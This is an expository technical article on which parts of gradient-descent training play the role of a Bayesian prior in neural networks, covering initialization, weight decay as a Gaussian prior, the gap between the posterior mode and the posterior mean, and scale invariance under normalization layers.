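# What plays the role of the prior in neural networks trained by gradient descent

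## Priors, posteriors and what gradient training has instead

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a question, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, a second distribution, which is then used for predictions. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are trained without a declared prior. A programmer sets the network's adjustable numbers at random, and stochastic gradient descent then corrects them step by step until the network fits its examples. Training still ends at some solutions far more often than at others that fit the examples just as well, and researchers have proposed several ingredients of the procedure as substitutes for the prior.

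### Networks, losses and stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, arranged in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector x and computes σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to every coordinate. One example of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of layers, their widths and the choice of σ make up the architecture. We write w for all the weights together and f_w for the function they compute.

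The loss L(w) measures how badly f_w does on the n training examples, averaged over them. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual choice is the log-loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the update

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) is the direction of steepest increase and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. An exact gradient requires a pass over all n examples, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch. The first w comes from the initialization distribution, typically independent Gaussians centred on zero.

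The loss rarely determines which w training should end at. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, points out that a large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit the training data perfectly but disagree wildly everywhere else. Even a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. One of Levine's examples is an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "move right" earned the same score. The agent had learned to move right, but this showed only when somebody moved the coin.

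### Bayes' rule for weights

A Bayesian handles this surplus of solutions by never choosing one. The prior p(w) says how plausible each weight setting is before the data D arrive. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator is the average of the likelihood over the prior, and since it does not depend on w it only makes the total come to one. With a log-loss the likelihood is the training loss in another form, because the sum of the n negative log-probabilities is nL(w). Hence

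p(w | D) ∝ exp(−n L(w)) p(w).

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) shows that squared error fits the same formula if we assume the targets have Gaussian noise of known size.

To predict the answer y for a new input x, the Bayesian averages over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) regard this averaging as the distinguishing property of the Bayesian approach. They describe ordinary training as a crude approximation that replaces the whole posterior with a single point. The approximation introduces little error when the posterior has one sharp peak. But a network usually has many different weight settings that fit the data well and disagree in their predictions, so averaging over them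 can give different predictions from the single point. Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a network of practical size, because it runs over millions or billions of dimensions, and this is a large part of why people use SGD instead.

### From weights to functions

Once the architecture is fixed, a distribution over weights determines a distribution over functions, because each draw of the weights w gives a function f_w. This distribution over functions depends heavily on the architecture, even in the smallest networks. For example, a network with one weight, f(x) = ax, and a network with two weights in sequence, f(x) = abx, can both compute every straight line through the origin and no other function. Suppose every weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope falls between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability of about 8% in the one-weight network and about 22% in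 the two-weight network, where it is a product of two Gaussians. Slopes steeper than 3 in either direction are also more likely in the two-weight network, at about 2% against 0.3%.

A noisy observation of y = 0.525 at x = 1 is equally far from the predictions of a slope of 0.05 and a slope of 1, so both slopes have the same likelihood. The posterior density is still higher for the flatter line, by 1.6 to 1 in the one-weight network and 7.4 to 1 in the two-weight network. Both networks have the same data and the same Gaussian prior on each weight, so the difference between these ratios comes from the architecture.

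The weight prior also distinguishes between weight settings that give identical predictions. In the two-weight network, the settings (√2, √2) and (4, ½) both give a slope of 2, so their outputs are the same, but the Gaussian puts about 457 times more density on the former. In general, the factors in the predictive integral that involve the data or the new answer depend on w only through f_w, so the integral over weights reduces to an integral over functions, weighted by the function prior. Roberts and Yaida derive the same result by starting with the joint prior distribution of the network's outputs on the training inputs and the new inputs, then conditioning it on the observed training answers. This gives exactly the same predictions as a posterior over weights, without having to compute that posterior. The derivation requires only that, for fixed weights, the output on one input is independent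 of the output on any other.

Two weight priors that induce the same distribution over functions are interchangeable for prediction, but the same weight prior can induce different distributions over functions in different networks. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) gives the example of swapping a ReLU for a sigmoid, which changes the distribution over functions even when depth, width and weight distribution stay the same. Wilson and Izmailov write that the prior over parameters, "in isolation, has no meaning."

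An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides decent evidence that architecture plus random weights already favours functions suited to images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a simple classifier working on raw pixels reached 54% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 71% when the images first went through a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position) with random, untrained weights. A penalty on large weights added only another 2 points. However, the experiment used the random network as a preprocessing step and did not compute a posterior.

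The map from weights to functions is hard to work with because many weight settings compute the same function. Some researchers therefore specify the prior directly over functions rather than over weights, an approach that *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) reviews. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

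### Three tests for a stand-in

If "prior" is defined loosely enough, every learning procedure has one. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites a common reading of the no-free-lunch theorem, on which any supervised learning algorithm includes some implicit prior. In that sense, SGD has a prior because it prefers some solutions to others. The question is more interesting if a prior must do all three things that p(w) does in Bayes' rule.

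The most obvious is ranking. For two weight settings u and v, Bayes' rule gives

p(u | D) / p(v | D) = exp(−n[L(u) − L(v)]) × p(u) / p(v).

If u and v fit the data equally well, the exponential equals 1 and the prior alone determines the odds. Only ratios matter, and the probabilities themselves can be extremely small. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that a random draw from the initialization distribution of the language model Pythia 31M behaves like the trained model at about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. This does not rule out the initialization distribution as a prior, because rival solutions may be even less likely.

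A very flexible model can still rank some functions above others. Wilson and Izmailov fitted a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10 images with random labels and got 100% accuracy on the training set and 10.4% on the test set, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same model reached 54.3% on the test set. The model could fit noise, but its prior still gave more probability to structured labellings. A network's ability to memorize random labels is therefore not evidence that it lacks a prior.

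A prior must also be independent of the data, so p(w) has to be the same distribution whatever the training set. Practitioners depart slightly from this rule when they tune a setting on held-out examples, and Bayesian statisticians often make similar compromises. Some uses of the word "prior" violate the rule completely. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes a "local" posterior, whose prior covers only the neighbourhood of a chosen point w*. When researchers use this construction to study a trained network, w* is the point that training reached, so the prior already depends on the data. Such a prior is useful for measuring the region around a solution, but it cannot explain why training arrived there.

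The most demanding part of a prior's role is that it enters the posterior only as a factor. Replacing p(w) with another prior q(w) multiplies the relative posterior weight of every w by exactly q(w)/p(w), whatever the data were. Learning rate, batch order and stopping time do not appear in the formula, but they do matter for SGD. Roberts and Yaida note that wide networks have a continuum of best-fitting weight settings, and that the distribution over the ones training finds depends critically on the initialization, the algorithm and its settings. An ingredient of training could therefore rank solutions independently of the data and still fail to be a prior, because its effect depends on the path that training took.

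### The candidates

Four parts of ordinary training are worth putting through these tests.

- The initialization distribution is an actual probability distribution over weights, chosen before training, and the architecture turns it into a distribution over functions.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which for plain SGD amounts to adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss, and such a penalty has the form of a Gaussian log-prior.
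- Normalization layers rescale the signals inside the network so that the overall size of the weights feeding into them no longer affects the output, which changes what a penalty on size can accomplish.
- The optimizer, with its learning rate, batch size and gradient noise, influences which of the many low-loss solutions training reaches.

Theory texts often simply treat the initialization distribution as the prior. Roberts and Yaida call it the most common choice to "simply reinterpret the initialization distribution" as the Bayesian prior, and they build their chapter on Bayesian learning on that choice. In a footnote, however, they distinguish the two. Minimizing the loss alone involves an initialization distribution but no prior. Minimizing the loss plus a penalty involves both, with the initialization distribution supplying the starting point and the prior supplying the penalty. Full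 Bayesian inference uses a prior but needs no initialization, since there is no search to start. They explain that the book actually uses a Gaussian prior with the variances that practitioners use for initialization.

The initialization distribution cannot in general be the prior. Suppose a programmer starts every training run from the same weights w₀. As a prior, this initialization would put all its probability on w₀, so Bayes' rule would return w₀ whatever the data. But SGD started at w₀ moves away from it and fits the data. The initialization distribution may still act like a prior under particular conditions, and those conditions have to be stated.

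Other authors choose a different prior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes the squared-norm penalty as the Gaussian prior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) studies gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, run until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The prior variance is then the noise temperature divided by the weight-decay coefficient, and does not depend on the width of the initialization. Scherlis and Belrose speak more loosely of a prior "related to initialization and regularization". These are different distributions, and they can give different odds between the same two solutions for the same network.

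### Why the choice matters

A growing body of theory applies claims about posteriors to trained networks. The main example is singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. *Patterning* (2026) uses the theory's measure of complexity, which determines which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. If SGD favoured the same algorithm, we might be able to predict which of two mechanisms a network will contain, as in the case of the coin-collecting agent.

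Whether it does is unsettled. Levine describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning and lists its extension to gradient descent as an open problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise states that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to SGD training is conjectural. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) writes that there is little a priori reason to expect a local search such as SGD to favor the same solutions as the posterior, but that empirical evidence that it does is growing.

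The strongest claim connecting gradient training to Bayesian inference is that training draws a sample from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is likely false for real networks, partly because SGD does not follow the posterior on small scales, within a single low-loss region. They defend the weaker claim that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of its basin, the set of weights from which training flows to that region. This claim still needs a prior to measure the basins, and Scherlis and Belrose use the initialization distribution for the basins' relative probabilities.

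## Weight decay as a Gaussian prior, and why the posterior mode is not the posterior

Weight decay is more directly linked to Bayes' rule than the other candidates, because the strength of its penalty sets the width of the corresponding Gaussian prior. However, training with weight decay produces a single setting of the weights, at best the one with the highest posterior density, and that setting's predictions can differ greatly from predictions averaged over the posterior.

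### From a penalty to a prior

In plain SGD, weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, which makes the penalized loss

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying this expression by n does not move its minimum. The same w therefore maximizes

exp(−n L(w)) × exp(−(nλ/2)‖w‖²).

The left factor is the likelihood. The right factor has the shape of a Gaussian prior, since independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance s² have a joint density proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2s²)). Matching the exponents gives

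s² = 1/(nλ).

So the minimum of the penalized loss is the point of highest posterior density under a Gaussian prior with this variance. Statisticians call that point the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, or the posterior mode. Other penalties correspond to other priors. For example, *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) pairs a penalty on the absolute values of the weights with a Laplace prior, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak at zero. The equivalence holds only for the global minimum, so SGD does not return the MAP estimate if it stops early or settles in a worse minimum.

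Because the formula includes n, the implied prior becomes narrower as the data set grows if λ stays fixed. With n = 50,000 examples and λ = 0.0005, the prior variance is 1/25 = 0.04, but with 5 million examples and the same λ it is 0.0004. The same thing happens if every training example is copied once. The mean loss does not change, so neither does the penalized minimum. But mistaking the copies for new observations doubles the log-likelihood, so the posterior mode stays at that minimum only if the prior variance halves.

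The dependence on n comes from averaging the loss. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) sums the loss over the examples instead, so the penalty coefficient alone determines the prior variance. Someone who trains on the mean loss has to make λ proportional to 1/n to keep the same prior for every data set. Otherwise the prior depends on the number of examples, though not on their content.

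The implied prior also differs from the initialization distribution. He initialization, a standard rule for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the fan-in, the number of inputs to its unit. A convolutional unit that applies 3 × 3 filters to 64 channels has a fan-in of 576, so its weights start with variance 2/576 ≈ 0.0035. The weight-decay prior in the example above has variance 0.04, more than 11 times as large. With λ = 0.0005, the two variances would be equal for this layer only if n were 576,000. They would still differ in layers with a different fan-in, because ordinary weight decay uses one λ for the whole network.

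### A network where the mode and the mean disagree

Choosing weight decay as the prior still leaves the question of what to do with the posterior. A small example shows how much this can matter. Widen the earlier two-weight network f(x) = abx to M hidden units, still with no nonlinearity:

f(x) = Σ aₘbₘ x,

where m runs from 1 to M. The slope of the line is now β = Σ aₘbₘ. Give every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/√M. Each product aₘbₘ then has variance 1/M, so the slope has variance 1 whatever the width. The data consist of one observation, y = 1 at x = 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1.

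Up to constants, the negative log-posterior is

5(β − 1)² + (√M/2) Σ(aₘ² + bₘ²).

To find the mode, first fix the slope and look for the cheapest weights that produce it. Since (|aₘ| − |bₘ|)² cannot be negative, aₘ² + bₘ² is at least 2|aₘbₘ|, with equality when |aₘ| = |bₘ|. The sum of the |aₘbₘ| is in turn at least |β|, with equality when no two products have opposite signs. The smallest possible penalty for slope β is therefore

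(√M/2) × 2|β| = √M |β|.

This is how a squared penalty on the weights becomes an absolute-value penalty on the slope. For positive β, setting the derivative of 5(β − 1)² + √M β to zero gives β = 1 − 0.1√M. Once this falls below zero the best slope is zero, so

β_MAP = max(0, 1 − 0.1√M).

At M = 25 the MAP slope is 0.5. At M = 100 the MAP slope and all the weights are 0, so the one observation has no effect on the fit.

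The posterior mean, by contrast, approaches 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 as M grows. The slope is then a sum of many small independent terms, so its prior approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Combining this Gaussian with the observation gives this value. For finite M, the posterior mean comes from integrating over the slope's exact prior density.

| Hidden units M | MAP slope | Posterior mean slope |
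|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 |

Both columns use the same prior, likelihood and data. The size of the gap depends on how the weight variance changes with width. If the variance stayed at 1 for every M, the penalty on the slope would be |β| at every width and the MAP slope would stay at 0.9. But the prior variance of the slope would be M instead of 1, so wider networks would have a much more spread-out prior over functions. A fixed weight decay coefficient therefore leaves the mode unchanged even though the function prior changes, and the mode collapses if the coefficient is adjusted with width to keep the function prior the same.

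### Density is not probability

The mode goes wrong because it compares densities at single points, whereas a probability is density times volume. The exact prior density of the slope separates the two. For M = 2, integrating over the weights gives a density proportional to exp(−√2|β|), which is exactly the factor that the MAP calculation uses. For M = 4 the density is

½ (1 + 2|β|) exp(−2|β|).

Here exp(−2|β|) is the highest prior density among weights with slope β, relative to the density at all-zero weights. The factor 1 + 2|β| appears because steeper slopes come from a larger volume of weight settings. MAP estimation omits this factor. At M = 100 the corresponding factor is a polynomial of degree 49, which grows fast enough to cancel most of the exponential penalty.

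High-dimensional Gaussians behave like this in general. The density of d independent Gaussians with standard deviation s is highest at the origin, but a thin shell of radius r around the origin has a volume proportional to r^(d−1). The probability of landing in the shell is proportional to

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/(2s²)),

which peaks at r = s√(d−1). A typical draw therefore has a norm close to s√d. The network with M = 100 has 200 weights of variance 0.1, so typical weight vectors have a norm of about 4.5, while the mode has a norm of 0. The single observation barely alters this, because it constrains one combination of the weights and leaves the rest free. Fewer than one in a billion posterior draws has a norm below 3. The mode is the most probable point only in the sense of density, and it is nothing like a sample.

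Kobialka and colleagues find related behaviour in networks with nonlinear units. They drew millions of posterior samples for narrow and wide networks trained on small regression and classification tasks. In the wide networks, many individual weights had distributions that looked like the Gaussian prior centred on zero. The data still had an effect, since strong correlations between weights remained. They attribute the resemblance to the prior to the many directions in a wide network's weight space along which the training outputs stay the same, at least to first order. The likelihood is flat along those directions, so the posterior there keeps the prior's variance. The argument approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around one good solution. Within that approximation, the mode is at the centre of every flat direction, and samples spread out around it.

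### The mode depends on the coordinates

Volume also depends on the choice of coordinates, so reparameterizing the model can move the mode. Suppose an invertible function R replaces the weights w with new parameters w′ = R(w). The probability of any region must stay the same, so the density at each point is divided by |det(dw′/dw)|, the factor by which R stretches volume there. This factor usually varies, so the network at the new density's highest point can compute a different function from the network at the old one's.

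Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, illustrate this with the inversion w′ = 1/w. For a single weight with a standard Gaussian prior, the density of w′, written in terms of the old weight, is proportional to w² exp(−w²/2). The old density peaks at w = 0, but the new one is zero there and peaks at w = ±√2. When they fitted a linear model to noisy observations in both coordinates, the inverted version no longer favored small coefficients and produced a less smooth curve. They also give an extreme case, w′ = (w − w₀)³ for any chosen w₀. The stretching factor vanishes at w₀, so the new density is infinite there, and w₀ becomes the MAP estimate whatever the data are. The posterior average is the same in all these coordinates.

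An obvious reply is to look for the most likely function instead of the most likely weights. In the network of M linear units the slope identifies the function, so this means finding the peak of the slope's posterior density. For very large M that density is Gaussian, and its peak is also its mean, 0.91. Most networks do not have such a convenient summary. Qiu and colleagues therefore derive a general objective,

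log p(D | w) + log p(w) − ½ log det J(w),

where J(w) measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each weight, averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs. The extra term favours weights whose perturbation changes the outputs little, and these correspond to flat minima of the loss.

In a synthetic regression problem where the prior and noise level were exactly right, Qiu and colleagues found that the function-based objective gave lower test error than ordinary MAP across a wide range of sample sizes and was less prone to fitting the noise. But when they set the assumed noise to ten times its true size, the function-based estimate underfitted badly, while ordinary MAP changed little.

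A more basic problem is that the matrix J(w) can be singular, which makes the density infinite regardless of the data. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens at any weight setting left unchanged by a symmetry of the network, such as one where two interchangeable hidden units have identical weights. In the M-unit network it happens when all the weights are zero, because changing any one of them then leaves the slope at zero. The true density of the slope at zero is finite for M > 1, but the objective diverges because its correction term is computed from a single weight setting and does not sum over all the settings that give the same slope.

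To avoid both the singularities and the heavy computation, Qiu and colleagues tested an approximation on ordinary networks. It reduced the error on seven of eight small regression data sets, but the improvements on images were slight. When they adapted a pretrained image network to CIFAR-10, accuracy was 96.4% against 96.3% for ordinary MAP, and the calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 2.1% against 2.6%. They conclude that the distinction between likely functions and likely parameters is less useful without a well-motivated prior. They also question how serious coordinate dependence is in practice, since researchers do not change coordinates during training and have developed their methods around the standard ones. This seems a fair defence of weight decay as a working method, but a weaker defence of the claim that the penalty represents a belief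 about functions, because the same belief gives a different answer in other coordinates.

### When a mode is good enough

With enough data, the posterior of a well-behaved model approaches a narrow Gaussian, whose mode is also its mean. Qiu and colleagues point out that even if a network's MAP weights equal its average weights, the function they compute need not equal the average function, because the outputs are nonlinear in the weights. The difference disappears when the posterior is so narrow that the network is nearly linear across it.

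The predictions can also agree while the weights remain widely spread. If the network with M = 100 receives 100 observations at x = 1, all equal to 1, and its prior stays fixed, the MAP slope rises from 0 to 0.99 and the posterior mean is about 0.999. The MAP weights have a norm of about 1.4, still far below the typical 4.5, but this hardly affects the predictions.

More observations move the MAP slope away from 0 only if the prior stays fixed. With one observation, the prior variance of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 10. If λ stays at 10 as observations accumulate, the prior precision grows in proportion to their number, and the MAP slope remains 0.

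The most likely function is sometimes further from the Bayesian average than the function given by the most likely weights (ordinary MAP). Qiu and colleagues compared the two in a regression model that adds two bumps of fixed position and width, with heights exp(w₁) and exp(w₂). The most likely function was closer to the average when the Gaussian prior on w₁ and w₂ was wide. When the prior was narrow, the posterior over the weights was also concentrated, and ordinary MAP was closer.

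### What a small weight norm means for a function

If training with weight decay aims for the mode, then among functions that fit the data equally well, it favors those with a smaller penalty. A ReLU unit contributes v σ(u·x − b) to the next layer, where u holds its input weights and v its output weights. Multiplying u and b by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the contribution unchanged. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, show that u and v must have equal norms at the minimum of the penalized loss, provided the penalty does not apply to the biases b. The squared penalty ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) then equals ‖u‖‖v‖, just as ½(a² + b²) became |ab| in the slope example.

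For a network with one hidden layer, this makes weight decay equivalent to the group lasso, a penalty that statisticians use to remove whole groups of variables. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so in a linear model it leaves many small coefficients. The product penalty grows at a constant rate from zero, so a unit that reduces the loss too little ends up with all its weights exactly zero. Parhi and Nowak conclude that weight decay favours networks with few active units. However, this depends on the units computing different functions. In the M-unit linear network, every unit computes the same line, so the penalty is the same whether one unit carries the whole slope or a hundred units share it.

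For functions of one variable, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, work out the exact cost. They consider networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width and unpenalized biases. The smallest value of half the squared weight norm that can represent f, or approximate it arbitrarily well, is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

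The integral measures the total change in the slope of f. A single ReLU unit bends the function at one point, by the absolute value of the product of its input and output weights, and the integral adds up these bends. The other term matters for functions like a steep straight line, which has no bends but still needs large weights. The penalty doesn't depend on where the bends are, because changing the biases moves them and the biases are not penalized.

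Joining the data points with straight lines therefore always achieves the minimum penalty, if the lines beyond the outermost points have suitable slopes. Other functions may achieve it too. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), which straight segments join with slopes 0, 1 and 2. This function has two bends of size 1, and its penalty is 2. A function that stays at zero until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 passes through the same points with one bend of size 2 and has the same penalty. So does a function that follows the parabola (x − 1)² between x = 1 and x = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor any of the three. Savarese and colleagues found that trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units fitted the same ten points with the same minimum penalty but computed different functions.

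With several inputs, the bends lie along lines or planes instead of at points. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) derives the corresponding penalty from the Radon transform, which records the integrals of a function over all such planes. In a deeper network, where a slope β is the product of L weights instead of two, the smallest possible value of half their squared norm is (L/2)|β|^(2/L). For L greater than 2, this rises from zero even more steeply than |β| does, so concentrating the function in a few paths reduces the penalty even more. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) proves a version of this for parallel deep subnetworks, where weight decay amounts to sparse regression on learned features. For standard fully connected deep networks, *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* (2021) obtains similar results with penalties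 that are related to weight decay but not always identical to it.

All these results describe the minimum of the penalized loss. They do not imply that a Gaussian prior on the weights puts most of its probability on sparse functions. In the M-unit network, choosing the weights with the smallest penalty for each slope gives an absolute-value penalty on the slope, which is the kind that produces exact zeros. But the full prior on the slope of a wide network is close to Gaussian and does not favour exact zeros.

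The most ambitious claim about small norms makes the same distinction. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates the norm to the Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes f. If N(f) is the smallest possible sum of the pth powers of the weights' absolute values, for any fixed p of at least 1, and δ is the spacing between allowed weight values, then

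N(f)/δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof works in both directions. A nonzero weight must be at least δ in size, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights, and a short program can list their values and positions. Recording each position takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights, which is where log₂ K(f) comes from. In the other direction, Musat stores the bits of a given program in the pattern of nonzero entries of a large, mostly zero weight matrix. A small extra circuit reads the pattern and runs the program.

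The theorem needs strong assumptions. To be able to run any program, the network must apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited working memory, and its weights must have a fixed precision. The result applies to exact global minima, and because it is asymptotic, it may rank two fairly simple functions incorrectly. It holds for every p ≥ 1, which suggests that it is about the number of nonzero weights and not specifically about squared norms or Gaussians. Musat also shows that minimizing the norm asymptotically compresses the data as well as MAP estimation does with a prior proportional to 2^(−K(f)), but only if the penalty coefficient grows with the logarithm of the task's complexity.

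Musat doubts that the equivalence extends from the minimum to the full prior. Suppose we draw all the weights of such a network independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a small-norm network goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost none of the networks drawn ever produce output. Whether the large-norm networks could still induce a sensible prior over programs remains open.

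The mode and the full prior agree better in a simpler model. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies networks with discrete weights that compute true-or-false functions. In these networks, the minimum weight norm needed to compute a function corresponds to the length of the function's shortest description as a list of alternatives, such as "A and B, or not C". Random weights already produce functions with short descriptions exponentially more often. Weight decay penalizes length further, which improved generalization significantly.

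## Weight decay in networks with normalization layers

In a network with normalization layers, scaling down most of the weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Weight decay therefore can't act on these weights as a Gaussian prior that favours some functions over others. It still makes these networks more accurate, mainly by changing how far each SGD step moves the weights.

### Why the size of the weights stops mattering

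Batch normalization takes the weighted sums that a unit produces for a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a trainable gain and adds a trainable shift. Doubling the unit's weights doubles the sums, their mean and their standard deviation, so the output does not change. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that weight normalization and layer normalization also keep the output unchanged when the weights are rescaled. Weight normalization divides a unit's weight vector by its length. Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation across all the units of a layer for a single example, so the output stays the same only if all the layer's weights are multiplied by the same factor.

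Weights with this property are scale-invariant: L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0. Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, rely on two consequences. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

w · ∇L(w) = 0,

so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w gives

∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α,

so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

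Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, give the example of a toy loss with two weights, L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²). At (1, 1) the loss is ½ and the gradient is (½, −½), which is perpendicular to the weight vector. At (2, 2) the loss is still ½, but the gradient is half as large, (¼, −¼). At the origin the formula gives 0/0, and points arbitrarily close to the origin have every loss between 0 and 1.

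### A penalty with no minimum

Shrinking any nonzero w slightly leaves the loss L(w) unchanged and lowers the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², so no nonzero w is even a local minimum of the penalized loss, as Li, Wang and Yu point out in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*. We can bring the penalized loss as close as we like to the lowest possible value of L by choosing a good direction and shrinking the weights towards zero. But the penalized loss is undefined at zero, so the MAP estimate does not exist.

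In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The network then has a definite output at w = 0, but the position of any minimum depends on this constant, which is unrelated to the data or the prior.

The full posterior does not have this problem. In classification the likelihood is never greater than 1, and the Gaussian prior integrates to 1, so their product has a finite integral and Bayes' rule works as usual. The posterior has no mode, because its density increases towards the origin along every direction, but Bayesian predictions do not need one. In the earlier example with M linear units, the posterior had a mode, but the mode summarized it poorly.

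### What weight decay does to the step size

Write u = w/‖w‖ for the direction of the weights and G for the length of the gradient at u. The gradient at w then has length G/‖w‖. One SGD step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ and adds a perpendicular piece of length ηG/‖w‖, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖².

Without decay, the weights can only get longer. With decay, long weights have weak gradients and shrink, while short weights have strong gradients and grow. If G stays roughly constant, the norm settles where the two effects cancel:

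‖w‖² ≈ G √(η/(2λ)).

Only the direction of the weights affects the function, and it changes approximately as if SGD were running on the unit sphere with learning rate η/‖w‖², called the effective learning rate. At the balance point this rate equals √(2ηλ)/G, so each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. Stronger decay shortens the weights, so each step turns them further. Van Laarhoven derived this balance from a simple model of the gradients. He gives the effective rate as √(η/λ), but his formula for the norm implies √(ηλ).

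Li, Lyu and Arora call the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. They approximate SGD by a continuous random process and assume that the size of the gradient noise stays constant, which was roughly true in their experiments. The fourth power of the norm then approaches its final value, and the error shrinks like exp(−4ηλt) after t steps. In the example above, the error falls by a factor of e every 5,000 steps, or about 13 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The initial norm therefore affects the step size only temporarily.

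Weight decay in networks with normalization layers doesn't fit the role of a prior. Halving either λ or η halves the product ηλ, so both changes lead to the same effective learning rate. But under the Gaussian correspondence, halving λ doubles the prior variance 1/(nλ), while halving η leaves it unchanged.

### Trading decay for a growing learning rate

For scale-invariant weights, it is even possible to remove weight decay entirely and get the same sequence of functions. Li and Arora prove this by rescaling the weights. Let ρ = 1 − ηλ, and define v_t = w_t/ρᵗ, which has the same direction as w_t and so computes the same function. Dividing the SGD update by ρᵗ⁺¹ and applying the scaling rule for gradients gives

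v_{t+1} = v_t − η ρ^(−2t−1) ∇L(v_t).

This is SGD without decay, with a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/ρ² at every step.

Their theorem also covers momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. For a 32-layer residual network with standard settings, the equivalent learning rate grows by 48% per epoch, which would multiply it by more than 40 trillion over 80 epochs. The weights grow too, but normalization cancels the effect of their size. Li and Arora trained this network with ordinary stepwise reductions in the learning rate and with the corresponding exponential schedule, and the two runs had similar trajectories and accuracy.

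The run with decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior and the run without it to a flat one, yet both compute the same function at every step. The benefit of decay on these weights therefore can't come from a belief that small weights are more plausible.

### Does the step size explain the benefit?

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that weight decay substantially improved a 32-layer residual network with batch normalization, trained on randomly flipped and cropped images. Test accuracy rose from 92.95% to 95.14% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.61% to 77.73% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes.

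Every layer except the last had batch normalization. In tests that applied decay to some layers and not others, decay on the normalized layers produced most of the gain, and decay on the last layer made little visible difference.

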